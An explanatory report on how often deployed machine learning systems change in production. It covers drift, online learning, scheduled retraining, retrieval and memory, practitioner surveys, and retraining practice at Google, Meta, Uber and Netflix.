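# How Often Deployed Machine Learning Systems Update Themselves in Production

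## What can change in a system after it is deployed?

A machine learning system is software that gets its answers from a model, a mathematical function whose numbers a computer has adjusted to fit a large set of examples. Spam filters, credit scores, film recommendations and chatbots all work this way. The numbers are called weights, and adjusting them is called training. Applying the trained model to a new case is called inference. Engineers call a system deployed, or in production, once its outputs reach real users or feed into real decisions.

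Inference alone does not change a model's weights, even after it has scored a billion messages, although people often speak of deployed systems as if they learned from everything they process. If a system behaves differently a month later, either its weights or something around them must have changed.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) separate a "building" phase from a "use" phase, and give an email spam filter as one example. During the building phase, the filter trains on messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam. It then uses the patterns it has learned to sort new mail in the use phase.

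A very simple filter of this kind gives every word a weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). During training, it adds η(y − p) to the weight of each word in the message, where y is the human label (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail) and η is a small step size. After enough messages, words typical of spam have higher weights than words typical of legitimate mail. The developers then stop training, save the weights and release the filter as a frozen model, meaning that its weights stay the same until someone replaces them.

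Suppose scammers start sending a polite notice that a parcel is waiting at customs and that the recipient must pay a small fee through a link. The training mail included many genuine courier notices but no scams of this sort. The filter gives the message a score of −2.2 (a spam probability of about 0.10) and delivers it to the inbox. A frozen filter will give every later copy the same score and deliver it too.

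### Drift and stale models

What has happened to this filter is called drift. If x is the input (here, the words of a message) and y is the right answer, then P(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. Their product is the joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x), so any change in the joint distribution must come from a change in one or both factors. *Frouros* (2022), the paper on a software library for detecting drift, defines data drift as a change in P(x) between two points in time and concept drift as a change in P(y|x).

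*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) illustrates a change in P(x) with a business that makes predictions about customers from socio-economic factors. As the customer base changes over the years, the relation between, say, income and buying may still hold, but the model receives many cases of a kind that was rare in its training data. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* gives a real example of a change in P(y|x). Words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" became strong signs of spam only after the "Nigerian money" scam appeared, in which the sender asked for help moving a fortune out of a Nigerian bank account.

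Terminology varies between papers. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives "virtual drift" as the usual term for a change in P(x) and "real drift" for a change in P(y|x), while *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution and notes that the two changes often occur together. In the parcel scam, messages about customs fees become more common, which changes P(x), and they are more likely to be spam than before, which changes P(y|x). If a mail server used to receive 20 genuine notices a week and now also receives 180 scams with the same wording, the probability of spam given that wording rises from 0 to 0.9. The best label depends partly on what the filter measures. A filter that also checked where the link leads might still separate the scams from the real notices, in which case its P(y|x) would hardly have changed.

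Spam drifts for a further reason, which Fawcett compares to an arms race: spammers change their messages because filters catch the old ones.

A model is stale when its training data is old enough to make its output measurably worse. Drift does not always make a model stale. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* describes the link between real drift and a model's error as vague and heavily dependent on the type of model and the set-up. When a model does become stale, the decline can be gradual. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier of questions on the Stack Exchange forums for 52 weeks. With training only at the start, its ability to rank the questions correctly declined over that period, but retraining every 13 weeks kept it much steadier. *AURA* (2026) tested a phishing detector on scam mail from each year between 2015 and 2025. On one of its two collections,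 the F1 score, which combines the share of scams caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.979 for mail from 2017 and 0.925 for mail from 2025. This moderate loss probably reflects changes in phishing more than changes in ordinary mail, because the legitimate mail in the test came from the old Enron archive.

A system's age in months is a poor guide to how much has changed since it was deployed. Google's *Production ML systems*, a training course for engineers, describes a model trained on data from July and August to predict flower purchases. It works for several months, then fails badly around Valentine's Day.

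### The parts that can change

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, sorts changes to a released system by layer. The layers are the model, the system around it (data sources, tools, and the system prompt), safeguards such as filters and thresholds, and the people who oversee it all. The system prompt is the standing instruction that a language model receives before the user's text. The breakdown below instead sorts changes by route.

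| What changes | What starts the change | How soon it takes effect | Whom it affects | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by online learning | Incoming data | Seconds to hours | Everyone who shares the model | Return to a saved checkpoint |
| Weights, by periodic retraining | A schedule, a trigger or an engineer | Hours to months | Everyone who shares the model | Put the old model back |
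| Retrieved data | An editor or an automatic feed | The next request after the store updates | Everyone whose requests search that store | Correct the entry or restore the old store |
| Stored memory | A user, or software that takes notes | A later message or session | Usually one user | Delete the entry |
| Prompts, rules and thresholds | The operator's staff | Minutes to days | Everyone under that configuration | Restore the previous version |
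| The vendor's model | The vendor | When the vendor switches | Every customer on that version | Go back, if the vendor still offers the old model |

**Online learning.** When a recipient reports the parcel scam as spam, the filter immediately applies its training rule. With a step size of 0.1 and a predicted spam probability of 0.10, the weight of each word in the message rises by 0.09. If three words matter ("parcel", "customs" and "fee"), the message's score rises from −2.2 to −1.93. After about ten reports, the probability passes one half and the scam starts going to the spam folder for everybody. Genuine courier notices contain the same three words, so their scores rise too, and some will go to the spam folder until users move them back to the inbox and those corrections lower the weights.

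SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, has a learning component that, roughly, counts how often each word or other fragment has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses these counts as weights. By default it also learns automatically as it scans. Mail that scores very high on SpamAssassin's other tests is fed to the learner as spam, and mail that scores very low is fed to it as legitimate. If the parcel scam scored low enough, the filter would record it as legitimate mail and become more likely to repeat the mistake. The manual for *sa-learn*, SpamAssassin's tool for training the filter by hand, recommends adding some hand-sorted mail and warns that without regular new messages the learned data "will become stale". The developers do not support training the learner on its own verdicts, because their experiments strongly indicated that this works badly.

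Correcting a mislabeled message is unusually easy with this tool. The user runs it again with the right label, and it first removes what it had learned from that message. Neural networks generally can't remove the effect of one example so easily, because each example changes many weights at once. Google's course therefore advises anyone who trains a model continuously to be able to return to an earlier snapshot of it.

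**Periodic retraining** leaves the deployed model unchanged while a separate process builds its replacement. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic form at Google, in which one program imports new data, a second trains a model on it, and a third puts the model into live service. Data may arrive in daily blocks, with each run reading only the most recent few. Most pipelines add checks, so a new model may never go live because it fails validation or is no better than the current one. Sometimes a model is held back because the system limits how often models are deployed.

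A nightly job of this kind learns about the parcel scam only if somebody has labelled copies of it. This constraint is common. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, and some could not retrain without freshly labelled data. Similarly, if the validation gate's test messages include no parcel scams, a model that catches them will score no better than the old one, and the gate may block its release. Many of the engineers dealt with this by adding failures from live use to their test data. They also released new models in stages, sometimes starting with a "shadow" stage in which no user sees the model's predictions, and some kept an old or simpler model ready as a fallback.

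Both ways of changing the weights depend on accurate labels. *SpamDam* (2024), a study of text-message spam, simulated an attacker who puts a brand name into harmless messages and reports them as spam. When these reports made up 1% of the spam examples, the resulting classifier flagged up to 54% of other harmless messages that contained the brand name. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a gate that tolerated a two-point drop would have accepted this model. An online learner without a gate would have had no check to block the change.

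**Retrieved data.** Suppose the filter includes a language model that looks up descriptions of known scams before it judges a message. If an analyst writes an entry on the parcel scam, that entry becomes part of the model's input when the next copy arrives, while the weights stay the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of swapping the copy of Wikipedia that a model searched. The questions covered 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the matching copy, but only 12% and 4% with the wrong one. People can read and correct the store because it is ordinary text, although the model still got about three in ten answers wrong with the right copy.

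A system's stored memory can change while its model stays the same. Suppose a user who often orders from abroad tells a mail assistant that notices from one courier are genuine. The assistant saves a note and adds it to the model's input when such a notice arrives. The note doesn't affect how it handles colleagues' mail. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, distinguishes this kind of external memory, which software changes by adding or editing entries, from memory in the weights, which changes only when the model does. The idea is older than chatbots. O'Reilly's *SpamAssassin as a Learning System*, a book chapter, explains that the filter keeps a separate automatic list of trusted senders for each user by default, but that an administrator can have all users share one. One person's correspondence then affects everyone's filter.

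**Prompts, rules and thresholds.** The operator's staff can also write a rule by hand, such as one that adds three points to any message that mentions a customs fee and links to an unfamiliar site. SpamAssassin's *Using sa-update* describes a channel that could deliver new rules to filters within minutes, whereas a full software release can take many months. This is probably the quickest deliberate way to respond to the parcel scam. SpamAssassin adds together the points from all its rules, so each rule affects how many points every other rule should add. Changing a threshold is even simpler. CERRE gives the example of a personnel department that lowers the shortlist cut-off in an applicant-ranking system, which changes the outcomes without any change to the code or training data.

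**The vendor's model.** Many companies build on a model that another company runs. If the vendor replaces it with a newer version, the filter may start catching the parcel scam overnight, or start missing something else, without the customer doing anything. Such changes can also affect systems further down a chain. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital's alarm system sets its thresholds using a risk score from a second vendor's software. If that vendor recalibrates the score, making it more accurate for elderly patients, the alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

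### Who decides on each change

In the strict sense, a system updates itself when no person decides on each change. SpamAssassin's automatic learning clearly meets this definition, while a hand-written rule or a new model that a team builds, tests and chooses to release clearly does not.

Many deployed systems fall in between. One engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues had a model that retrained automatically every day. People choose the schedule, the training data and the score a new model must reach, but after that nobody has to review each new model. The deployed weights stay fixed between releases, while the system as a whole updates itself within limits that people have set. If a manager must approve each new model, as happens at some companies, the same pipeline becomes a system that people update, though its release schedule looks the same from outside. Google's course blurs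 a related distinction by using "dynamic" or "online" training for both models that train continuously and models that train often.

The same distinction applies to parts of the system other than the weights. A document store may refresh itself every night from a news feed, and a chatbot may select by itself which details about a user to save, while the underlying model does not change.

The EU AI Act's term for self-updating is "adaptiveness", which the Commission's guidelines explain as self-learning capabilities that let a system's behaviour change while it is in use. Adaptiveness is optional, so a frozen model can still count as an AI system under the Act. According to the guidelines, an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs, but different results do not prove that a system has adapted. An edited document, a new memory entry or a vendor's release can each change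 the answer to the same question, and a user who sees only the answers cannot reliably distinguish these from a change in the weights.

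## What do practitioners say about how often they retrain?

The most direct figures come from DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs free courses for people who work with data. Its 2025–2026 survey asked, "How often do you retrain your models in production?" According to DataTalks.Club's *Machine Learning & MLOps*, 48% do not retrain, 28% retrain when performance drops, 20% retrain on a schedule such as weekly or monthly, and 4% use continuous or online learning. The *Machine Learning & MLOps* results from the previous edition, *AI, Data Engineering & MLOps Survey 2024–2025*, which ran in December 2024 and January 2025, were nearly the same, at 44%, 29%, 23% and 3%.

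By these figures, almost half of practitioners do not update their deployed models, and perhaps one in thirty has a model that learns continuously. Both estimates are based on fewer answers than they appear to be.

### How many people the percentages stand for

The 2025–2026 survey had 79 respondents, according to DataTalks.Club's *Respondent Demographics*, but DataTalks.Club doesn't say how many answered the retraining question. The percentages suggest 25, because 48%, 28%, 20% and 4% of 25 are exactly 12, 7, 5 and 1 people. Totals of 50 or 75 would also fit, but the neighbouring questions point to a small group. For example, the shares who named deployment, skills and monitoring as their biggest challenges (69%, 54% and 46%) match 18, 14 and 12 people out of 26. So the 4% who learn continuously are probably one person.

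The earlier survey, DataTalks.Club's *How Do Data Professionals Use MLOps Tools and Frameworks?* (Kuka, 2025), was much larger. It reports that over 200 people were surveyed and gives the shares to one decimal place. Those shares are consistent with about 196 answers, with three people left over who may have answered something else.

| Answer | 2024–2025 | People, if 196 answered | 2025–2026 | People, if 25 answered |
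|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not retrain | 43.9% | 86 | 48% | 12 |
| Retrain when performance drops | 28.6% | 56 | 28% | 7 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 23% | 45 | 20% | 5 |
| Continuous or online learning | 3.1% | 6 | 4% | 1 |

If the 25 people were a random sample of all practitioners, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.1% to 20% for continuous learning and 28% to 69% for not retraining. The first interval is too wide to show whether continuous learning is very rare or fairly common. The rise from 44% to 48% between the two years is a difference of one person in 25, so it is not evidence of a trend. Six people out of 196 give a narrower interval, roughly 1% to 7%. However, neither group was a random sample, and the intervals account only for random sampling error.

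Some of the 44% who said they do not retrain had no model to retrain. In the 2024–2025 survey, 25% of respondents had no model in production, and 38.5% said in answer to another question that they do not deploy models. If the 25% (about 49 people) all chose "do not retrain", then 37 of the remaining 147 people, or 25%, had a live model and never retrained it. The same calculation with the 38.5% figure gives 11 of 121, or 9%. These are lower limits, since some people without a model may have picked another answer, but the true share among teams with live models could be well below 44%.

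The answer options also add uncertainty. The question is about frequency, but two of the four options describe what triggers retraining. Someone who retrains "when performance drops" might do it every week or once in three years. Such retraining also depends on someone noticing the drop, and 57.9% of the respondents in 2024–2025 did not monitor their models in production. "Continuous" learning is ambiguous too. A respondent with a nightly retraining job could have called it "online" learning, as Google's course does with frequent retraining, so the six continuous learners may include some periodic retrainers.

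### Automation and monitoring in other surveys

An older survey, *Production Machine Learning Survey Results* (Rosenthal, 2019), asked "How often do the majority of models get retrained?" It received 40 responses through Twitter and a private Slack group. The most common answer was "Randomly", followed by "Monthly". Most people who retrained by hand did so at random times, while automatic retraining ran at a set frequency. This makes sense, since people retraining by hand can wait until they have a reason or the time to do it.

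Rosenthal warned against assuming that every team that retrains irregularly is careless. A recommender system gains a lot from new data about each user, but a simple model with a few inputs may have already learned all it can from a small data set, so retraining it would change little. Rosenthal's former team aimed to retrain daily because its data was small enough to make this easy and because frequent runs exposed data errors sooner.

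*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on a larger survey from early 2022, which covered automation but not how often people retrain. The researchers collected 188 complete responses from 25 countries. They asked whether the respondent's organisation follows MLOps principles, giving the example "do you have an automated pipeline to retrain and deploy your ML models?" Of the 168 people who answered, 70.9% said no. Those who said yes mentioned general tools for automated software release, such as GitLab CI/CD and Azure DevOps, and specialised ones, such as MLflow and Amazon's SageMaker.

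The 70.9% figure suggests that in 2022 most of these practitioners' models changed only when a person changed them. Those models may still have been retrained regularly, since a team that retrains by hand every month would have to answer no. A team with an automatic pipeline might also answer no if it didn't know the word "MLOps". *Initial Insights on MLOps* (2024) reports that some organisations have adopted similar methods without being aware of the guidelines.

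Zimelewicz and colleagues report a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is far too small for 168 answers. The usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.709 × 0.291 / 168), gives about 7 points. Dividing that by √1,000 gives roughly their figure, and they drew 1,000 simulated samples, so their margin probably describes the precision of the simulation rather than that of the survey. If the sample were random, the answers would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 64% to 78%. However, the researchers recruited through partner companies and social media, and most respondents worked in Europe or South America, with Brazil the largest group.

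This survey and a later one seem to disagree about how common monitoring is. In the survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues, 33% of respondents said that under 20% of deployed projects have their models monitored, and another 21% put the share at 20% to 40%. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), 77% of the 91 practitioners said that they monitor their systems. Of all 91, 47% used automated techniques, 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on user feedback.

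Monitoring may have become more common between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. A practitioner who monitors one system out of ten can answer yes to Naveed and colleagues and still fall in the lowest band of the earlier survey. The samples also differ. The 2025 respondents came mainly from Pakistan, Australia and the United States. The researchers found 63 of them through social media and direct messages and paid the other 28 through a recruitment site.

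The practitioners in the 2025 study named retraining, sometimes triggered automatically, as a remedy for falling accuracy and for drift, but Naveed and colleagues did not ask how often they retrain. When asked how long it takes to find and fix a problem in a live system, 44% of respondents said one to two days and about 40% said three days or more. These times cover slow responses and crashed servers as well as stale models, so they give only a rough idea of how quickly a team could replace a faulty model.

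### What retraining looks like from day to day

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams retrain on a schedule. It gives a fuller account of the 18 interviews with machine learning engineers reported in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. The engineers' companies typically ran a chain of data jobs at fixed times, often daily, with separate jobs to fetch new records, clean them and compute the model's inputs. Many teams simply added retraining to this chain as another job.

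Retraining intervals ranged from hourly to every few months, and could differ between models in the same company. None of the practitioners described a scientific procedure for choosing them. An engineer at a financial technology company said the cadence was "just like, finger to the wind". A team working on recommender systems retrained as often as its computers allowed, starting a new run of three to four hours as soon as the last one finished. A cybersecurity company retrained every day because one daily job was simpler to manage than separate schedules.

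Frequent retraining keeps a model current only if fresh labels are available, and labels often arrive late. One engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for feedback on live predictions and sometimes never received it. Another company hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day by hand. When a pipeline retrains daily, late labels can make a run fail because there is nothing new to train on. Two teams that both report daily retraining may therefore have models trained on data of quite different ages.

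A model's age can make retraining seem less frequent than it is, because a model's design can stay in service for years while its weights are much newer. An engineer at a website builder said that some of the company's models had been around for six or seven years, but the engineer's team retrained every few months.

Training usually ran automatically in these companies, but Shankar and colleagues found that engineers personally reviewed the test scores and supervised a new model's move from one stage of release to the next. Doing this for a model that retrains every few hours seems impractical, so engineers probably supervise new designs and larger changes most closely. Still, a survey that covers only retraining would miss this human step, so it could not distinguish a system that updates itself from one that people update with automatic help.

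### Why teams prefer to retrain

Researchers have proposed many techniques for making a model cope with drift, but the engineers mostly preferred to train a new model on fresh data. One reason was that finding the cause of a fault in a live model could take a long time, and a new model might restore performance before anyone understood the fault.

Teams that retrain regularly also don't have to decide whether drift has happened. The alternative is to track each input and raise an alarm when its distribution changes, which means setting a threshold for every alarm. With many inputs, some alarm will nearly always go off. The recommender engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and engineers elsewhere had begun to ignore or silence theirs. The finance engineer found that drift measurements could help explain a drop in performance afterwards but could not prevent it.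 Nightly retraining does not depend on such alarms, and it takes little compute if the model is small.

Seven of the engineers told Shankar and colleagues that frequent retraining took care of slow, natural drift. Their accounts are encouraging but limited evidence, since one of the seven, the finance engineer, also admitted to having no idea how well the models perform on live data. Engineers who get feedback two weeks late, or not at all, can't easily tell whether retraining has solved the problem.

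Retraining did not fix every problem. Corrupted or missing data caused sudden failures, and training on such data can pass the fault on to the new model. Drift also affected some steps outside the model. One team sorted a numerical input into ranges before passing it to the model, and as the data changed, the old boundaries became useless and needed refitting too. For a specific, recognisable mistake, a rule could be quicker than retraining. The financial technology company's support chatbot might invent a shop's opening hours, so its engineers filtered out suggested replies that mentioned a time. They found such filters more effective than trying to retrain the model to give the right reply.

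### Teams that build on language models

A team that uses another company's language model often cannot retrain it, or has no reason to, so surveys of these teams cover other changes. The investment firm Amplify Partners surveyed hundreds of engineers for *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025). More than half updated their models at least monthly, and 17% did so weekly. They updated prompts more often, with 70% doing so at least monthly and one in ten daily.

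Updates appear much more frequent in these numbers than in those from DataTalks.Club, but "updating" a model probably means something different here. Yaron connects the figure with the steady arrival of new models from vendors, which suggests that many respondents were switching between releases. Switching changes the weights behind the product, but the vendor trained those weights and the customer chose when to switch. Some of the updates may have been the teams' own work, since 41% of respondents fine-tuned models, meaning they trained an existing model further on their own examples.

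The 2026 edition shows more clearly how many teams can change weights themselves. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), 94% of the 1,048 respondents used closed models, whose weights the vendor keeps. Only 17% used an open model that their own team had fine-tuned, and 9% used one their organisation had trained from scratch (respondents could choose several answers). Almost half (48%) had no fine-tuning pipeline. Most of these engineers edit the prompt when they want a model to behave differently, according to Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026).

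The most common deliberate update to language-model products is a change to the prompt. In 2025, 31% of Yaron's respondents had no structured tool for managing their prompts. Without one, a team could have trouble tracing prompt changes and working out why its product behaved differently last month.

### Who answers, and what a survey counts

None of these surveys drew a random sample, and their respondents had very different jobs. In *DataTalks.Club Community Demographics* (Kuka, 2025), 28.5% of respondents worked in data engineering and infrastructure and 26.8% in data science and machine learning. More than a third were at entry level, and 14.8% were freelancers or other independent professionals. A data engineer who supplies data to a model may not know when somebody else retrains it. Many members are also still learning. In the 2025–2026 survey, 29% of those who answered a question on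 skills had learned MLOps through DataTalks.Club. These factors probably raise the share of respondents who say they do not retrain.

Other samples lean towards experienced teams. *The State of Production ML in 2025* (Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning, 2025) has 135 responses, mostly from machine learning engineers and MLOps specialists. Of these respondents, 84% had automated software release, whereas half of DataTalks.Club's 2024–2025 respondents had no such automation for machine learning. The Institute did not ask about retraining frequency, but its respondents would very likely have reported retraining more often than DataTalks.Club's. The Berkeley interviews are the extreme case, because Shankar and colleagues recruited people responsible for "regular retraining" and so could not find out how many teams never retrain. By contrast, machine learning engineers made up just 1%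 of respondents to the 2026 survey of language-model products, and about 68% of respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people.

The organisations behind the surveys may also gain from certain results. DataRobot, which sells tools for deploying models, uses *Driving Innovation with AI* to promote a survey in which users of "enterprise-ready" tools report fewer problems than users of free, open-source ones. Amplify Partners invests in technology companies and ran its 2026 survey with two software firms, Notion and Vercel. DataTalks.Club calls retraining "a clear gap for many teams" and states openly in its *AI & Data Landscape* form that it uses the survey to design courses. The form offers a raffle and a planted tree in return for an answer. These interests can affect which questions the organisations ask and whether a team that leaves a good model alone counts as having a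 problem, but they don't make the figures false.

Records from running systems avoid some of these difficulties because they don't depend on anyone's memory or choice of words. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, for example, uses measurements from the language-model systems of more than a thousand customers. However, Datadog sells monitoring software, so the sample includes only organisations that already pay to monitor their systems.

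Even a perfect sample of practitioners would count people or teams, but a reader may want to know how many models are retrained. Suppose ten small firms each run one frozen model, and an eleventh firm retrains 200 models every night. A survey of the firms would find that 91% do not retrain, although 95% of the models are retrained daily. The number of models per organisation varies by at least this much in practice. In the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's survey, about 40% of respondents had between two and nine models in production, while 13% had 100 to 1,000 and 2% had more than 1,000. Even if every respondent had the fewest models their answer allows, the 15% with 100 or more would run more than half of all the models. Counting predictions instead would give the most weight to the systems that handle the most traffic.

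## How often do large technology companies retrain?

A few large companies account for a large share of any count of models. In their published records, the most common interval between training runs is about a day. Some pipelines train hundreds of models a day, while others train one every few months. Many newly trained models are never deployed.

### One night in a retraining pipeline

Meta automatically retrains LEAP, the model it uses to choose hardware for its training jobs, every night. The company has more than 20 types of hardware, and the same job can run much faster on one type than on another. LEAP predicts the job's speed on each type before the job starts. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the retraining pipeline.

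Each finished job adds its settings and measured speed to a table, and the pipeline starts when a day's records arrive. It trains the new model on the last 30 days of records, or about 750,000 attempts to run a job. Nobody has to label the data, because the measured speed is the value the model learns to predict.

Next, software checks the data. LEAP's pipeline drops records with a missing or zero speed. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, an engineering post from October 2025, describes broader checks, such as those for values of the wrong type or shifts in a distribution. According to Uber, many severe incidents begin with a change in the incoming data, such as unexpected empty values.

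After training, the pipeline tests the new model on data it has not seen, which for LEAP is the most recent day. The test data should be newer than the training data. Meta once scored LEAP on records from inside its training window, which overstated its accuracy on later days by more than 20 percentage points. A validation gate that relied on such a test could pass a model that had mostly memorised old cases.

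At the gate, many pipelines compare the new model with the live one. *Trinity* (2026), a paper on a recommender system for users with little history, gives an exact rule with two conditions:

- The new model must have a higher AUC. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen item that a user clicked above one that the user did not click.
- The ratio of actual to predicted clicks must not become worse by more than a small tolerance. If a model predicts 1,000 clicks and users make 1,100, the ratio is 1.1, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would score 1.

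If the new model fails either condition, the old one stays in use. The developers added this check because their users' behaviour changed so much from day to day that training on some days' data made the model worse.

Askari and colleagues describe no such pass mark for LEAP. Each completed production run saves a new version and then moves a "production pointer", a stored reference to the version Meta's software should load. Over 30 consecutive nights, LEAP predicted between 73.5% and 80.6% of job speeds to within 20%. Some of this variation arises because each night's model is tested on a different day's jobs. Meta can probably manage without a strict pass mark because LEAP's mistakes do little harm. A job on unsuitable hardware still finishes, and if LEAP fails to load, the scheduler places jobs without it.

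More than 75% of Uber's critical online uses of machine learning include a shadow stage before a new model is released. A model that passes this stage initially handles a small share of the traffic. If error rates, response times or CPU use cross a threshold, software automatically restores the previous version. A model can make wrong predictions without crossing any of these thresholds, so Uber also monitors the predictions and sends alerts when they look unusual.

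Restoring an old model can require more than its old weights. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends treating the model, the definitions of its inputs and any search indexes it uses as one unit, because an old model may not work with new versions of the others. LEAP's pipeline does part of this by packing a table of past job speeds into each version. Each nightly release therefore changes both the weights and some of the data the model reads, and moving the pointer back restores both. Meta keeps old versions only for a limited time.

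### Google's 3,000 pipelines

The largest published study of production machine learning pipelines is now several years old. In it, Xin and colleagues analysed the records of 3,000 pipelines at Google, which trained over 450,000 models in about four months. The pipelines belonged to hundreds of teams working on products such as advertising, video recommendations and maps.

Most of the pipelines trained about one model a day, but the mean was seven because a small number trained far more. About 34 pipelines (1.12%) trained more than 100 models a day, and some trained close to a thousand. Even one such pipeline in a hundred can have this effect. If 99 pipelines train one model a day and one trains 601, the mean is seven.

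The study's totals give a lower average of about four models per active day, since 450,000 models across 3,000 pipelines is 150 each, and the pipelines were active for 36 days on average. The two averages probably differ because the mean of seven counts every pipeline's daily rate equally, while the average from the totals gives more weight to pipelines that were active for longer. A pipeline that trained 50 models in two days and then stopped would raise the first average much more than the second. One model a day is the better figure for a typical pipeline.

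Even that figure counts training runs, which do not always use new data. Teams often trained several models side by side to compare them, or repeated a run after changing the code. In 57% of cases, consecutive runs in the same pipeline shared more than three quarters of their data.

About 80% of the models trained were never released. A pipeline trained an average of about three unreleased models between releases, which would mean that about 75% were never released. The 80% figure also includes models trained before a pipeline's first release or after its last, which may explain the difference. The average gap between releases was about 40 hours, roughly 15 hours longer than the average gap between training runs.

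Xin and colleagues regard most of the unreleased models as potentially wasted computation but could not find a simple cause. Changes in the data and in the code were about equally common for released and unreleased models. They also ruled out limits on how often a pipeline may release a model, reasoning that training took 168 hours on average, much longer than the 40 hours between releases. This argument is weak because a pipeline can train several models at once, so new models could still arrive faster than the limit allows.

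Some of the unreleased models may have failed validation, since about half of the pipelines included validation steps that can block a release. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) gives evidence that rejecting most new models can improve results. In an experiment on forecasting cryptocurrency markets, a gate compared each new model with the current one on later data, over a total of 48 weeks. It rejected 414 of 528 proposed replacements (78%), and the forecasts were better than with replacement on a fixed schedule. Market data is very noisy, however, so a gate on a platform with steadier data might reject fewer models.

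Xin and colleagues included only pipelines that had trained at least one model and released at least one, so their figures measure how often active pipelines retrain, not what share of Google's models are retrained. If a team had trained a model a year earlier and left it in service, its pipeline would not appear in the study. The study also would not count a model as frozen if its pipeline stopped partway through the four months while the model stayed in use.

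### Facebook's schedules and the cost of a stale model

How often a model should be retrained depends heavily on the task. *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) lists how often Facebook, now Meta, trained the models behind its main services.

| Service | What the models do | How often they train | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Choose which kinds of content to search, and search them | Hourly | A few hours |
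| Sigma | Detect spam and other unusual activity | More than once a day | A few hours |
| News Feed | Rank posts | Daily | Many hours |
| Language translation | Translate posts | Weekly | Days |
| Speech recognition | Caption videos | Weekly | Many hours |
| Lumos | Identify what an image contains | Every few months | Many hours |
| Facer | Recognise a user's friends in photos | After a set number of new photos | A few seconds |

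Models are mostly retrained more often when their subject matter changes faster. People post new content and invent new kinds of spam every day, while photographs of dogs change little from year to year. Search trained hourly even though each run took a few hours, so its runs must have overlapped.

A single product can contain models of very different ages. In Facer, each user had a small model that retrained when enough new photos arrived. It was built on a general face-recognition model that Facebook retrained much less often. Hazelwood and colleagues give that interval as "many months" in one place and "every few years" in another. The table also leaves out some changes to the weights, since News Feed's ranking model learned continuously between its daily runs.

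Hazelwood and colleagues asked what would happen if Facebook could not train its models for a week, a month or six months. Advertising would suffer within hours, because a one-day-old model was measurably worse than a one-hour-old one, though the paper does not give the size of the difference. The models that detect offensive content needed frequent retraining because, like spam filters, they faced an arms race.

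More recent papers measure how much performance drops when models go without updates. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) compares models that go without updates for an hour with models updated every ten minutes. On three data sets, the AUC of the models without updates was 0.19%, 1.29% and 2.24% lower. The wide range suggests that the effect of an hour without updates depends heavily on the data. The comparison ignores the time needed to deliver each update, so the benefit of frequent updates could be smaller in live use.

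Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, tested longer gaps after training. Their model predicts clicks on adverts in a system that handles about a hundred thousand requests a second. In the main offline test, its prediction error was 0.81% lower than its predecessor's. This advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day since the model last trained. At that rate it would disappear in about 16 days, but the test covered gaps of only zero to four days, so the decline might speed up or slow down later.

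Throughout this test, the model received up-to-date records of what each user had seen and clicked, and only its weights were old. Fresh input therefore did not fully make up for old weights, at least for this kind of advertising.

### Daily and weekly schedules in 2025 and 2026

Published accounts from the last two years describe retraining intervals similar to those in the older studies. Uber runs thousands of models and retrains many of them daily or weekly. It also reports more than 20,000 training jobs a month. Even if none were experiments, 20,000 jobs could retrain only about 670 models daily or about 4,600 weekly. Uber must therefore retrain most of its models less than once a day, unless one job often trains several models.

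In response to the decline they had measured, Ploshkin and colleagues began updating their advertising model every day. Each update continues training the existing model on clicks from the latest three days. Preparing the data and then training and releasing the model takes time, so the live model is still one to two days behind. They suggest that more frequent updates could bring further gains.

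Netflix trains GenPage, a model that builds a user's whole homepage, on two schedules. Retraining a model this large from scratch every day would be too expensive, according to *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), so Netflix does so only at longer intervals, using data from a long period. On the days in between, it continues training from the previous day's checkpoint, using the newest day's data and a sample of older data. The older data helps prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns from new examples. The daily update also adds newly released films and shows to the model's vocabulary.

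GenPage's recommendations can also change within a single visit, even though the weights stay the same, because the model receives the user's latest actions as input. In a live test, these actions quickly affected its next recommendations, and the effect faded after a day or two.

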